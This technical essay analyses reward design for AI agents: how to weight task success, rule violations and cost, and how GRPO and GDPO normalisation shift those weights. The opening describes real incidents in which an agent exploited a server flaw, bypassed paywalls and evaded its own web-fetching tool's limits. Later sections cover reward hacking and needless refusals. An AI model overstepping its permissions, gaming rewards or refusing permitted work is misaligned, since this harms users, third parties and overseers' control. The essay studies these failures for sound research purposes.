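- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
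- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-fetching tool

Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House on the cases and notified each agency involved.

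Anthropic does not attribute these cases to reward weights, and the actions alone are not enough to tell whether the reward gave too much weight to finishing. An agent that has learned to accept violations can leave the same log as one that fails to recognise a restriction. A heavier legality penalty might help with the first problem, but the second also needs training examples that show the agent what a restriction looks like.

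### Legality against cost

When an agent needs data that requires a fee, it can legally pay, ask the user to pay, or report that it couldn't get the data. Each option takes money or time that a workaround would save. The legal route also took more calls in the refund example, where run A needed 12 and run B needed four, partly because A waited for a supervisor.

The trade-off between legality and cost has the weakest evidence of the three. Cost leaderboards report the total cost of a run, so they don't show how much approvals add. To measure that, a developer would have to log approvals and rule checks separately, or run the same agent on matched tasks with and without the rule.

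Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds, 100 of them above the agent's limit, and each approval takes three minutes of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour, or $2. An agent that asks for approval only when a refund exceeds its limit adds $200 in costs, while one that asks every time, to be safe, adds $2,000. A policy that applied the rule correctly would save the extra $1,800 without any loss of legality.

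A cost term that counts only the agent's own calls would reward it for passing work to someone else. Run C, which declined the request after two calls, has the best cost score of the four. But the shop still owes the refund, and an employee now has to handle it. If that takes ten minutes at the same wage, the refusal costs about $6.70, more than three times as much as the approval in run A. Adding a charge for the handover fixes this, but the charge must stay well below the penalty for a violation, or the agent will prefer to break the rule when it has no legal way to complete the request.

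Enforcing legality also leads to needless refusals, which developers can measure. Liu removed most of the financial assistant's needless refusals, and the finished system still broke far fewer rules than its predecessor, so the improvement in compliance did not depend on most of those refusals.

Extra checks can also be worth their cost. In three HAL benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results, such as writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and agents may find it easier to verify their work on tasks they were going to solve anyway. The figures also cover only checks on the answer. Looking up whether a payment needs approval makes a run more likely to be legal, but there's no reason to expect it to raise the success rate as much.

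### When the trade-off is real

A trade-off between two policies may reflect the policies more than the task. Comparing P and Q suggests that the shop must accept violations to complete more refunds. If a new agent completed 90% of requests with no violations, it would dominate both and show that the apparent trade-off was only a limit of the earlier agents. Nobody can rule this out from a chart, because the true front is usually impossible to compute and, as Li and colleagues note, training methods can only approximate it.

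Training with different reward weights gives some evidence about how much room is left. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With each of three training methods, they gave accuracy half of the total weight in one setting and a quarter in another, and the rest went to brevity and clarity. The figures are averages over the undominated versions of the model from each training run.

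| Training method | Accuracy, weight 0.5 | Accuracy, weight 0.25 | Length, weight 0.5 | Length, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2% | 83.7% | 701 | 650 |
| RLOO | 82.7% | 83.0% | 677 | 565 |
| REINFORCE | 78.9% | 77.8% | 837 | 676 |

Halving the weight on accuracy made the answers 7% to 19% shorter and changed accuracy by about a point at most. Accuracy rose slightly for two of the three methods, though differences this small may be noise. In this range, the model could shorten its answers with little effect on accuracy because they contained text it didn't need. Shortening them further must eventually remove necessary steps, but these weights didn't reach that point.

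Following instructions can likewise help an agent succeed. In more than 60% of the failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench (a test of reproducing published research), the agent's final answer violated an explicit benchmark instruction. Many of these instructions probably specified the answer's content or format, so following them would have improved both legality and accuracy.

Some tasks make the trade-off unavoidable. If an invoice needs two signatures and has only one, an agent cannot both pay it and obey the rule, however well it is trained. If company policy requires a supervisor to read each large refund request, even a perfect agent has to wait for the supervisor. A developer can identify many of these cases without a chart by asking whether a careful human employee with the same tools and permissions could have done the job legally at lower cost. If so, better training data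 or a better tool may remove the conflict, and the developer should try those before deciding how many violations a completed task is worth.

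## Choosing the weights

A developer can check the exchange rates in a weighted sum by working out how the weights would rank runs whose proper order is obvious. Suppose the shop scores each refund run with

reward = success − v × violations − c × calls/10.

Success is 1 if the customer got the money and 0 otherwise. It needs no weight of its own, because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. One violation cancels the reward from v completed refunds, and ten calls cancel the reward from c completed refunds.

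| Run | Reward | c = 0.5, v = 0.2 | c = 0.1, v = 0.5 | c = 0.1, v = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approved payment, 12 calls | 1 − 1.2c | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B: unauthorised payment, 4 calls | 1 − v − 0.4c | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| C: refusal, 2 calls | −0.2c | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| D: approved payment, 30 calls | 1 − 3c | −0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Comparing the formulas in pairs gives the points at which the ranking changes:

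- B beats A when v is below 0.8c, because B saves eight calls.
- C beats D when c exceeds 0.357, because D's 28 extra calls then cost more than the refund is worth.
- C beats A when c exceeds 1.
- C beats B when v exceeds 1 − 0.2c.

If the shop wants the order A, D, C, B, it needs c between 0 and 0.357 and v above 1 − 0.2c. The penalty for a violation therefore has to be about as large as the credit for a successful refund, since B earns full credit for success and C earns none.

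### Two published rewards

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, train small language models on tasks that involve several services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. At the end of a run, the agent receives

R = 0.85P − 0.20V − 0.01n + 0.10F + 0.05F·D·e.

P is the increase in the weighted share of task checks passed, and V is the increase in the weighted share of invariants (conditions that must keep holding) that the agent has broken. The number of invalid actions is n. F is 1 if the run passes every execution check and ends with a valid answer, and D is 1 if the agent followed the protocol for finding tools. The efficiency score e rises from 0 to 1 as the agent uses fewer turns.

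Full progress adds 0.85 to the score, and breaking every invariant subtracts 0.20, less than a quarter as much. An agent that completes the task but breaks every invariant therefore scores at least 0.65, while one that does half the task legally scores about 0.43. An agent that stops at the start scores 0.

The bonuses may further reduce the effective penalty for violations, since Yu and colleagues do not specify whether the execution checks behind F include the invariants. If they don't, the run that breaks every invariant can score 0.80. On the harder tasks, an agent could also gain 0.05 by finishing in 30 turns instead of 40. If the task has five equally weighted invariants, breaking one lowers the reward by only 0.04, so a shortcut that breaks one and saves those ten turns would raise the reward overall.

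Yu and colleagues give no reason for these weights and report no training with others. One of their test benchmarks, Claw-Eval, multiplies the score for completion and robustness by a safety score, so a sufficiently unsafe run scores zero even if it finishes the task. Their largest model improved from 14.4% to 23.6% on this benchmark, but without a training run that used a larger penalty for violations, nobody can tell whether the small penalty helped or hurt.

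Koenigstein's AgensFlow, which learns which models and steps to use for each sort of task, has a simpler reward:

reward = quality − 0.3 × tokens/8,000 − 0.15 × retries.

A judge scores quality from 0 to 1. Using 8,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3 of what a full quality score adds, and a retry lowers it by as much as using 4,000 tokens. Koenigstein notes that operators can adjust the weights to their priorities, but she neither explains the default values nor tests others.

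Her results can be used to check the token penalty. The learned system used an average of 14,870 tokens per task, compared with 12,960 for a fixed pipeline. At 0.3 per 8,000 tokens, the penalty for the extra tokens is 0.072. The judge that supplied the reward measured a quality gain of 0.087, which is more than the penalty, but a panel of three judges measured a gain of 0.068, which is slightly less.

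This assumes that the penalty keeps growing above 8,000 tokens. Koenigstein calls that number a cap but doesn't specify whether the penalty stops growing there. If it does, an average run from either system receives the full 0.3 penalty, and using slightly fewer tokens doesn't improve its reward.

### Tuning by trial and error

Developers usually choose weights by training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training automated cars. For eight of the papers, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and in all eight cases they had revised the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward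 by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a training algorithm and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried an average of 4.1 different sets of values.

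In 53% of cases, the final reward was flawed enough that even a perfectly trained agent would not have done the task properly for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. With these weights, the best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had ranked the four states by how good each one seemed, and few considered the total reward the agent would collect over many steps. Rewarding each useful tool call risks the same mistake, which a single score for the whole run avoids.

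Weights that work in one training set-up can also fail in another. Of the 22 participants whose rewards worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did, then repeated this after lowering the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. These results come from one toy world, so the effect may be weaker for language models, but the old weights may still not work after a developer changes the model or training method.

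Language models can now tune the weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six systems, most of which have a language model write a reward, train a simulated robot on it, and then have the model revise the reward. Later rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights. Using these systems saves labor, but most of them still select the reward whose agent scores best on a benchmark, so a fault in the benchmark carries over into the weights.

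### Checking the weights before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that need little or no training. The examples here apply them to the refund agent.

| Possible fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a method instead of an outcome | Credit for every order look-up |
| Ranking runs differently from people | B scores above C |
| Accepting too much risk | Attempting a payment scores well even if it will probably be unauthorised |
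| A loophole that agents learn | Trained agents repeat a useless action because it earns reward |
| A missing outcome | No charge for the customer's waiting time |
| Counting an outcome twice | A refusal counts as a failure and a violation |
| Tuning by trial and error | The developer adjusts the weights until one model does well |
| An incomplete description | The developer never records where a cap applies |

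Failing any of the checks on methods, ranking, risk or loopholes reveals an actual fault in the reward. The other four are warnings.

Knox and colleagues checked whether published driving rewards rank a car that stays parked above one that crashes halfway through its trip. Of the nine rewards described in enough detail for the comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

The two that passed failed the test of risk. That test looks for the probability of success p at which trying and not trying score the same:

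score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with 10 points for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The ranking looks sensible, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 4 points, so the reward favors driving it. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

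The refund weights have the same problem. With c = 0.1 and v = 1.2, the four runs come out in the right order. But suppose each attempt to pay ends like B with probability r and like A otherwise. Attempting scores higher than refusing until r reaches 80%. To make refusal better once the risk exceeds r, the shop needs

v > (1 − c)/r + 0.8c.

For a risk of one in a hundred, the penalty v has to exceed 90. A penalty just above 1 is enough to rank single runs correctly, but it allows many violations when the agent isn't sure how an action will turn out.

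With such a heavy penalty, an agent that still drives badly could learn not to drive at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its proper value as the driving improves. Learned multipliers do something similar automatically by adjusting a penalty during training.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a more practical objection, that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour somewhere in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests using tools that generate critical driving scenarios as the basis for automatic checks. The refund agent's developer could base the first checks on logged runs that went wrong.

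### Working out the weights

The developer first needs to put the terms on a common scale, and Knox and colleagues suggest money. If a completed refund saves $6.70 of an employee's time and ten calls cost 20 cents, c is 0.03. Even preventing a death can be valued this way, and the US Department of Transportation put the figure at $11.6 million in 2020. Breaking the law is harder to convert, because the penalties include fines, lost time and prison, and they leave out the harm to other people. When money doesn't work, the developer can rescale each term to run from 0 to 1, as *TherapyGym* (2026) does with nine measures of a therapy chatbot's skill.

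Next, the developer writes down pairs of runs whose order is clear and solves for weights that preserve that order. Each pair gives an inequality like those at the start of this section, and a standard linear program can find weights that satisfy them all with some margin. The pairs can also compare mixtures of outcomes. For example, "Refusing is better than paying with a 1% chance of a violation" requires v to exceed 90.

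Sometimes no weights produce the desired ranking. Suppose the shop prefers that the agent make ten calls looking for a legal way to pay before it refuses, rather than refuse after two. Ranking those two runs that way requires a negative c, while ranking A above D requires a positive one. The developer then has to change the formula, for example by penalizing calls only in successful runs and giving some credit for the search.

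When weights satisfy only some of the pairs, Muslimani and colleagues use the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* to measure agreement. With no ties, it is the number of pairs the reward orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total. The refund weights c = 0.1 and v = 0.5 order five of the six pairs correctly, for a coefficient of 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so the coefficient doesn't reflect the seriousness of the one error, which ranks an unauthorised payment above a refusal.

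Showing people this coefficient seems to help them choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could see how their weights scored 15 pairs of landings that an expert had ranked, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Adjusting the weights was still tedious, at 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without, so the researchers developed a way to learn a reward directly from the ranked pairs.

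The pairs cover only runs that the developer thought of, so the penalty also needs a lower bound based on the most that any violation could gain. If no refund run exceeds 40 calls, the worst legal run fails after 40 and scores −4c. The best illegal run pays after a single call and scores 1 − 0.1c before the penalty. Every legal run therefore beats every illegal one if

v > 1 + 3.9c,

or 1.39 when c is 0.1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies the same reasoning to rewards that arrive at every step, with a penalty large enough that any action leading to an unsafe state is worth less than any safe one.

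That bound covers violations that the agent is certain to commit. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) also consider violations that happen by chance. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of an unsafe outcome, whatever the task reward. The size of that penalty depends partly on how much control the agent has over what happens. They warn that a penalty much larger than necessary slows learning. A checker that misses violations raises the required penalty.

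### Varying the weights

The last step is to train with several sets of weights and record success, violations and cost separately for each set. *TherapyGym* tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Without a penalty, the chatbot's skills still improved, but its violation rate was 0.43, compared with 0.13 at a penalty of 0.1. Measuring skill alone would not have shown the need for a penalty. The two larger penalties often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training.

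A small penalty can be enough to reduce violations that gain the agent nothing. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two agents whose training differed only in a penalty that led one of them to explore more widely. The penalty was weighted at one-fortieth of the success reward. After its first attempt at an action that the environment did not allow, the penalised agent made about 5 more such attempts per run, compared with about 10 for the other agent. Wider exploration reduced these attempts because repeating a failure reveals nothing new. The penalised agent also succeeded more often. However, a penalty that small would not deter an unauthorised payment, because the payment completes the task.

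Two other experiments suggest that the balance between terms has fairly little effect on task success. *CAREAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to write clinical orders, weights format, reasoning and answer 1:3:6. Changing this to 1:1:1 or 1:6:3 lowered accuracy (F1 score) by 0.8 to 4.2 points on three datasets. *RetroAgent* (2026) plans chemical syntheses and has two penalties, one for using up its search budget and one for long routes. Removing either lowered first-attempt success from 53% to about 51%, which is within the variation between runs. Doubling both lowered it to 48%, so the overall size of the penalties seems to have mattered more than their balance. A wrong weight does the most harm when the agent can benefit from breaking a rule, and neither experiment tested such a case.

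Even well-tested weights reflect only the cases the developer considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the reward was written for, and act cautiously in others. A developer can apply this by storing the list of ranked pairs with the weights, and adding pairs for each new type of task before giving it to the agent.

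### Pricing violations or forbidding them

All of this assumes that a violation should carry a finite penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. The best argument for this is that agents act under uncertainty. If no benefit could justify any chance of a violation, an agent that can't be certain of staying legal should never act. A car that wasn't allowed to risk a collision, for example, could never be driven. People accept some risk in practice, and governments put a value on small risks of death because they have to choose between policies that all carry some. Developers who don't state a penalty still train with the one their reward implies, and stating it at least lets others object. Penalties can also vary with the severity of the violation.

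The best argument for forbidding violations instead of penalizing them is that a penalty permits a violation whenever the gain is large enough. The shop might choose v = 1.39 because no violation in a refund can gain more than that. If it later gives the agent supplier contracts and counts each as worth 50 refunds, the same penalty would no longer deter violations there. A prohibition doesn't depend on an estimate of the gain. It also fits how most people understand the law, since they don't think being able to afford a fine entitles someone to commit the offence. And because harm to other people is hard to measure and easy to leave out, a penalty for breaking the law will probably be too low.

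When an agent is unsure whether an action is legal, a gate works as a penalty, often a small one, rather than a prohibition. Under the gate L × (0.8S + 0.2E), A scored 0.94, C scored 0.19 and B scored 0, so attempting to pay beats refusing whenever the payment has more than a 20% chance of being legal. Setting v = 1.2 gives almost exactly the same tolerance. To forbid unauthorised payments outright, the shop would have to make the payment tool reject any large refund that lacks an approval, whatever the agent has learned.

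The choice between banning illegal actions and penalising them should depend on whether the agent always has an option that it knows is legal. The refund agent does, because it can look up its limit, ask for approval or decline. Banning unauthorised payments would at worst delay some refunds, so the case for a ban is strong. An agent that writes product descriptions can't be sure that no reader will find one misleading, so banning any risk of misleading readers would teach it to write nothing. A penalty is better for rules of that kind, provided the developer sets its size from an acceptable level of risk.

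A reward can combine a gate with penalties. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to avoid unsafe answers without refusing too much. Its reward gives 0 to any response with a hallucinated tool call and subtracts 0.4 for each retrieval fault. But an unsafe answer with one retrieval fault scores −0.4, which is worse than the score for a hallucinated tool call, the act the gate is supposed to forbid. As with the lunar robot, the gate also applies to the penalty, so a forbidden act cancels it.

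## How training changes the weights

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by that group's standard deviation, so the effect of a fault also depends on the other runs in its group. The weights the agent trains on therefore differ somewhat from the ones the developer wrote into the reward.

### One violation in a group of eight

The table shows an example with eight runs of one task, scored with ToolRLA's penalty of 10 for breaking a rule. Seven runs are legal and score between 1.5 and 3. The eighth earns 3 points but breaks a rule, so it scores −7. The last column shows the advantages the legal runs would get without the eighth run.

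| Reward | Number of runs | Advantage | Advantage without the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +0.58 | +1.25 |
| 2.5 | 2 | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.26 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +0.10 | −1.66 |
| −7 | 1 | −2.61 | |

The violator raises the group's standard deviation from 0.52 to 3.13, so half a point of reward changes the advantage by 0.16 instead of 0.97. Training would strongly discourage the worst legal run if the violator weren't in the group, but slightly encourages it when the violator is included. A refund run as wasteful as D could get a positive advantage just because another run in its group paid without approval.

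A larger penalty makes this worse and hardly deters the violator any more:

| Penalty | Best legal run | Worst legal run | Violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.78 | −0.21 | −2.51 |
| 10 | +0.58 | +0.10 | −2.61 |
| 20 | +0.48 | +0.24 | −2.64 |

Within a single group, the terms keep their written weights relative to each other. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO multiplies every run's distance from the mean by the same number, which leaves the ratios between the terms unchanged. The distortion appears between groups, so over the whole of training, the same wasted calls count six times as much in the group without a violator as in the group with one.

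How much this matters depends on how often the agent breaks rules. If it does so in 1% of runs, only 8% of groups of eight runs include one that breaks a rule, but at 5% a third of groups do.

### When every run breaks the rule

If the other seven runs had also broken the rule, each of the eight would lose 10 points. The group mean would fall by 10 too, so the penalty would cancel out of the advantages. The three runs that earned 3 points before the penalty would each get an advantage of +1.07, and the agent would learn to break the rule more efficiently.

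The penalty has no effect in GRPO when every run in a group breaks the rule, which happens most with agents that break it most often. An agent that breaks the rule in 90% of its runs produces a group of eight violators 43% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an agent that breaks it in half of its runs. An agent that always breaks the rule never gets any signal against it, however large the penalty. Training it first on examples of legal runs, as Hasan and colleagues did with their contracts, gives GRPO legal runs to compare with the violations.

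The model learns nothing from groups with equal rewards, and such groups are common. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found them in 28% to 45% of cases on mathematics problems marked right or wrong. The paper's remedy adds a few invented rewards to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. Adding one imaginary legal run with a reward of 2 to the group of eight violators would give all the real runs negative advantages, between −0.16 and −0.66. The remedy raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points, but the paper does not test it on violations.

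### When only a minor term varies

The opposite problem arises when runs tie on everything important. If all eight refund runs succeed legally and differ only in their number of calls, the cost term supplies the whole standard deviation. A weight of 0.2 on cost then gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.002, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

w(x − mean(x)) / (w · std(x)) = (x − mean(x)) / std(x).

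*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows mathematically that when all the sampled answers in a group agree, a small bonus still produces full-sized advantages, even if it is too small to ever rank a minority answer above a majority answer.

The effect can be harmless or even useful when an agent already succeeds legally, because the agent can then work on reducing its costs. It is more harmful when every run fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward at each step for predicting what it would observe next. In groups where every run failed, most of the variation in reward came from the predictions. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

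Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. All three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without that reward. When Wang subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. Discarding groups in which every run failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. Most of these figures come from one training run each. Wang's software also pooled the rewards of up to 200 single steps per group, which permits much larger advantages than a group of eight whole runs does.

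Small differences in reward may also be only noise from the critic. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a group's contribution to training is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum. A language model judge could cause this problem by giving equally good runs slightly different scores.

### Normalising each term separately

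Two methods normalise each reward term within the group before adding the terms together, whereas GRPO adds them first. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MO-GRPO* to stop the term with the largest variance from dominating the others. If two uncorrelated terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. With separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

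Ichihara and colleagues mainly tested translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more, and training with GRPO improved it while making translations less accurate. One model, asked for easily readable Japanese, answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. For a Llama model translating into Chinese, 15% of outputs were not in Chinese before training, 69% after GRPO, and 6% after MO-GRPO.

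A better reward fixed most of this without a new training method. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. A separate language model rated GRPO's translations above the untrained model's in 71.5% of cases, and MO-GRPO's in 74%.

*Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization*, or GDPO, is the better-known version. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute

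A = w₁ · (r₁ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + … + wₙ · (rₙ − mean(rₙ)) / std(rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the terms of the reward and the means and standard deviations come from the group. They then normalise A once more across the whole training batch, which contains many groups. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds terms. Without that last step, training occasionally failed.

Liu and colleagues consider a group of two runs scored with two pass/fail rewards. GRPO gives the runs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (They divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by n, as in the tables above, would give −1 and +1.) They argue that a run that passes both tests when the other fails both deserves a stronger signal than one that passes a single extra test. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2, and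 −0.71 and +0.71 in the other two cases.

They also object that GRPO gives equal advantages to runs that reach the same total in different ways. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also happens with continuous scores, and uses GDPO to train models that describe images. But if the weights in the sum express what the developer wants, two runs with the same total are equally good, and there is no reason to give them different advantages.

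GDPO doesn't always distinguish them either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three runs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised terms are exact opposites and cancel when added, although Liu and colleagues state otherwise. The more convincing argument for GDPO is that it stops one term from dominating the others because of its scale.

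### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The tool-calling agents had one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. The mathematics models had one reward for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The programming models had one reward for passing tests and one for passing them within the length limit, and in some runs a third for code that ran without errors. The table shows selected results, in percent.

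| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | Accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
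| | Over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, two rewards | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Over the length limit | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| CodeContests, three rewards | Tests passed | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Over the length limit | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with errors | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five training runs. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On AIME, a hard competition, both methods lowered every model's accuracy from its level before training (29.8% for the smallest model and 55.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model), so GDPO's advantage there was a smaller drop in accuracy.

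Other researchers found less benefit from GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of coding model with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, tried four variants of GDPO on a search agent, and all four failed. That is one practitioner's log, but it suggests that the published gains may not always carry over.

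### Easy terms

Neither method prevents the agent from learning the easiest reward term first. In the mathematics experiments, this was the length term, because writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. The models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this on the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on accuracy at 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong AIME answers, which moved by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. A developer who halved the weight and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the weight didn't matter.

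What worked better was to condition the easy term on the hard one, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The accuracy loss early in training was then small. These are the AIME results, in percent:

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO overlong | GDPO accuracy | GDPO overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| For short correct answers | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

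Training with GDPO on the conditioned reward made the model more accurate and removed most of its overlong answers, which had made up 86% of its answers before training. GRPO benefited less, with accuracy rising on AIME but falling or staying the same on the other four benchmarks. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight made overlong answers steadily more common, as expected.

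If the refund agent earns the cost reward only in runs that succeed legally, the condition also helps when every run in a group fails. None of those runs earns the cost reward, so there is no small difference in savings for GRPO to magnify.

### What separate normalisation costs

Separate normalisation discards the size of a penalty. In the group of eight, split the reward into a task term, on which the violator scores 3, and a legality term, on which it scores −10. With equal weights, and before the final step across the batch, the advantages are:

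| Run | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, 3 | +0.58 | +1.45 |
| Legal, 2.5 | +0.42 | +0.50 |
| Legal, 2 | +0.26 | −0.45 |
| Legal, 1.5 | +0.10 | −1.40 |
| Violator | −2.61 | −1.58 |

GDPO restores the differences between the legal runs, but it discourages the violation barely more than the worst legal run. A penalty of 5 or 1,000 would give the same figures. If the worst legal run had earned 1 point instead of 1.5, GDPO would have scored it below the violating run (−1.74 against −1.68), even though the reward as written puts the legal run 8 points higher. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one term is safety and another is style.

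The developer can fix this by putting the weight on the normalised legality term. In a group of eight runs with one other term, weighted 1, a legality weight above 2 ranks every legal run above every violator. This is because legal and illegal runs differ by at least 2 on a normalised pass/fail legality term, while no two runs can differ by more than 4 on the other term. If success and cost are two separate terms, each weighted 1, the legality weight has to exceed 4. The weight has no effect when all eight runs break the rule, because the legality term is then zero for all of them.

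Rare events also count for more. If a share p of the group breaks the rule, legal and illegal runs differ on the legality term by

1 / √(p(1 − p)).

When each reward term is standardized within a group of runs, the gap between compliant and violating runs on the legality term is 2 if half the runs are violators, 3.0 if one in eight is and 8.1 if one in 64 is. The extra pressure against rare violations may be welcome, but it applies equally to rare false alarms. Standardizing also magnifies trivial differences in cost. If seven runs make 12 calls and the eighth makes 13, the eighth gets −2.65 on the cost term, the same as if it had made 40.

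Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) met a related problem when they trained an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* Many runs tied on a reward term, and one unusually good run gave all the tied ones a negative advantage. They replaced each normalised score with the run's rank in the group, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For seven tied runs and one better one, this changes the advantages from −0.38 and +2.65 to −0.14 and +1. Ranking limits the size of the effect but doesn't remove it, because the tied runs still get a negative advantage, in the same proportion to the better run's as before. Ranking raised the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.77 on a 0-to-1 scale.

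Their treatment of safety is more useful. They apply a veto after normalisation instead of including violations in the reward. A legal run keeps its advantage, while a violating run gets a fixed advantage of −λ whatever else it did. Adding only this veto to GDPO cut the violation rate from 7.6% to 2.8%, but also lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. The complete method, which also rewards single turns of the conversation, reached a violation rate of 2.1% and a quality of 0.82. GRPO, which adds every term into one reward, had a violation rate of 11.5%.

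Because the veto is applied after the comparison within the group, it doesn't cancel out when every run breaks the rule. All eight runs get −λ, so training discourages all of them, though the penalty doesn't indicate what the agent should do instead. A legal run that comes last on all five of Song and colleagues' performance terms gets −5, so their claim that every violator ends up below every legal run is true only if λ exceeds 5.

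### Leaving out the division

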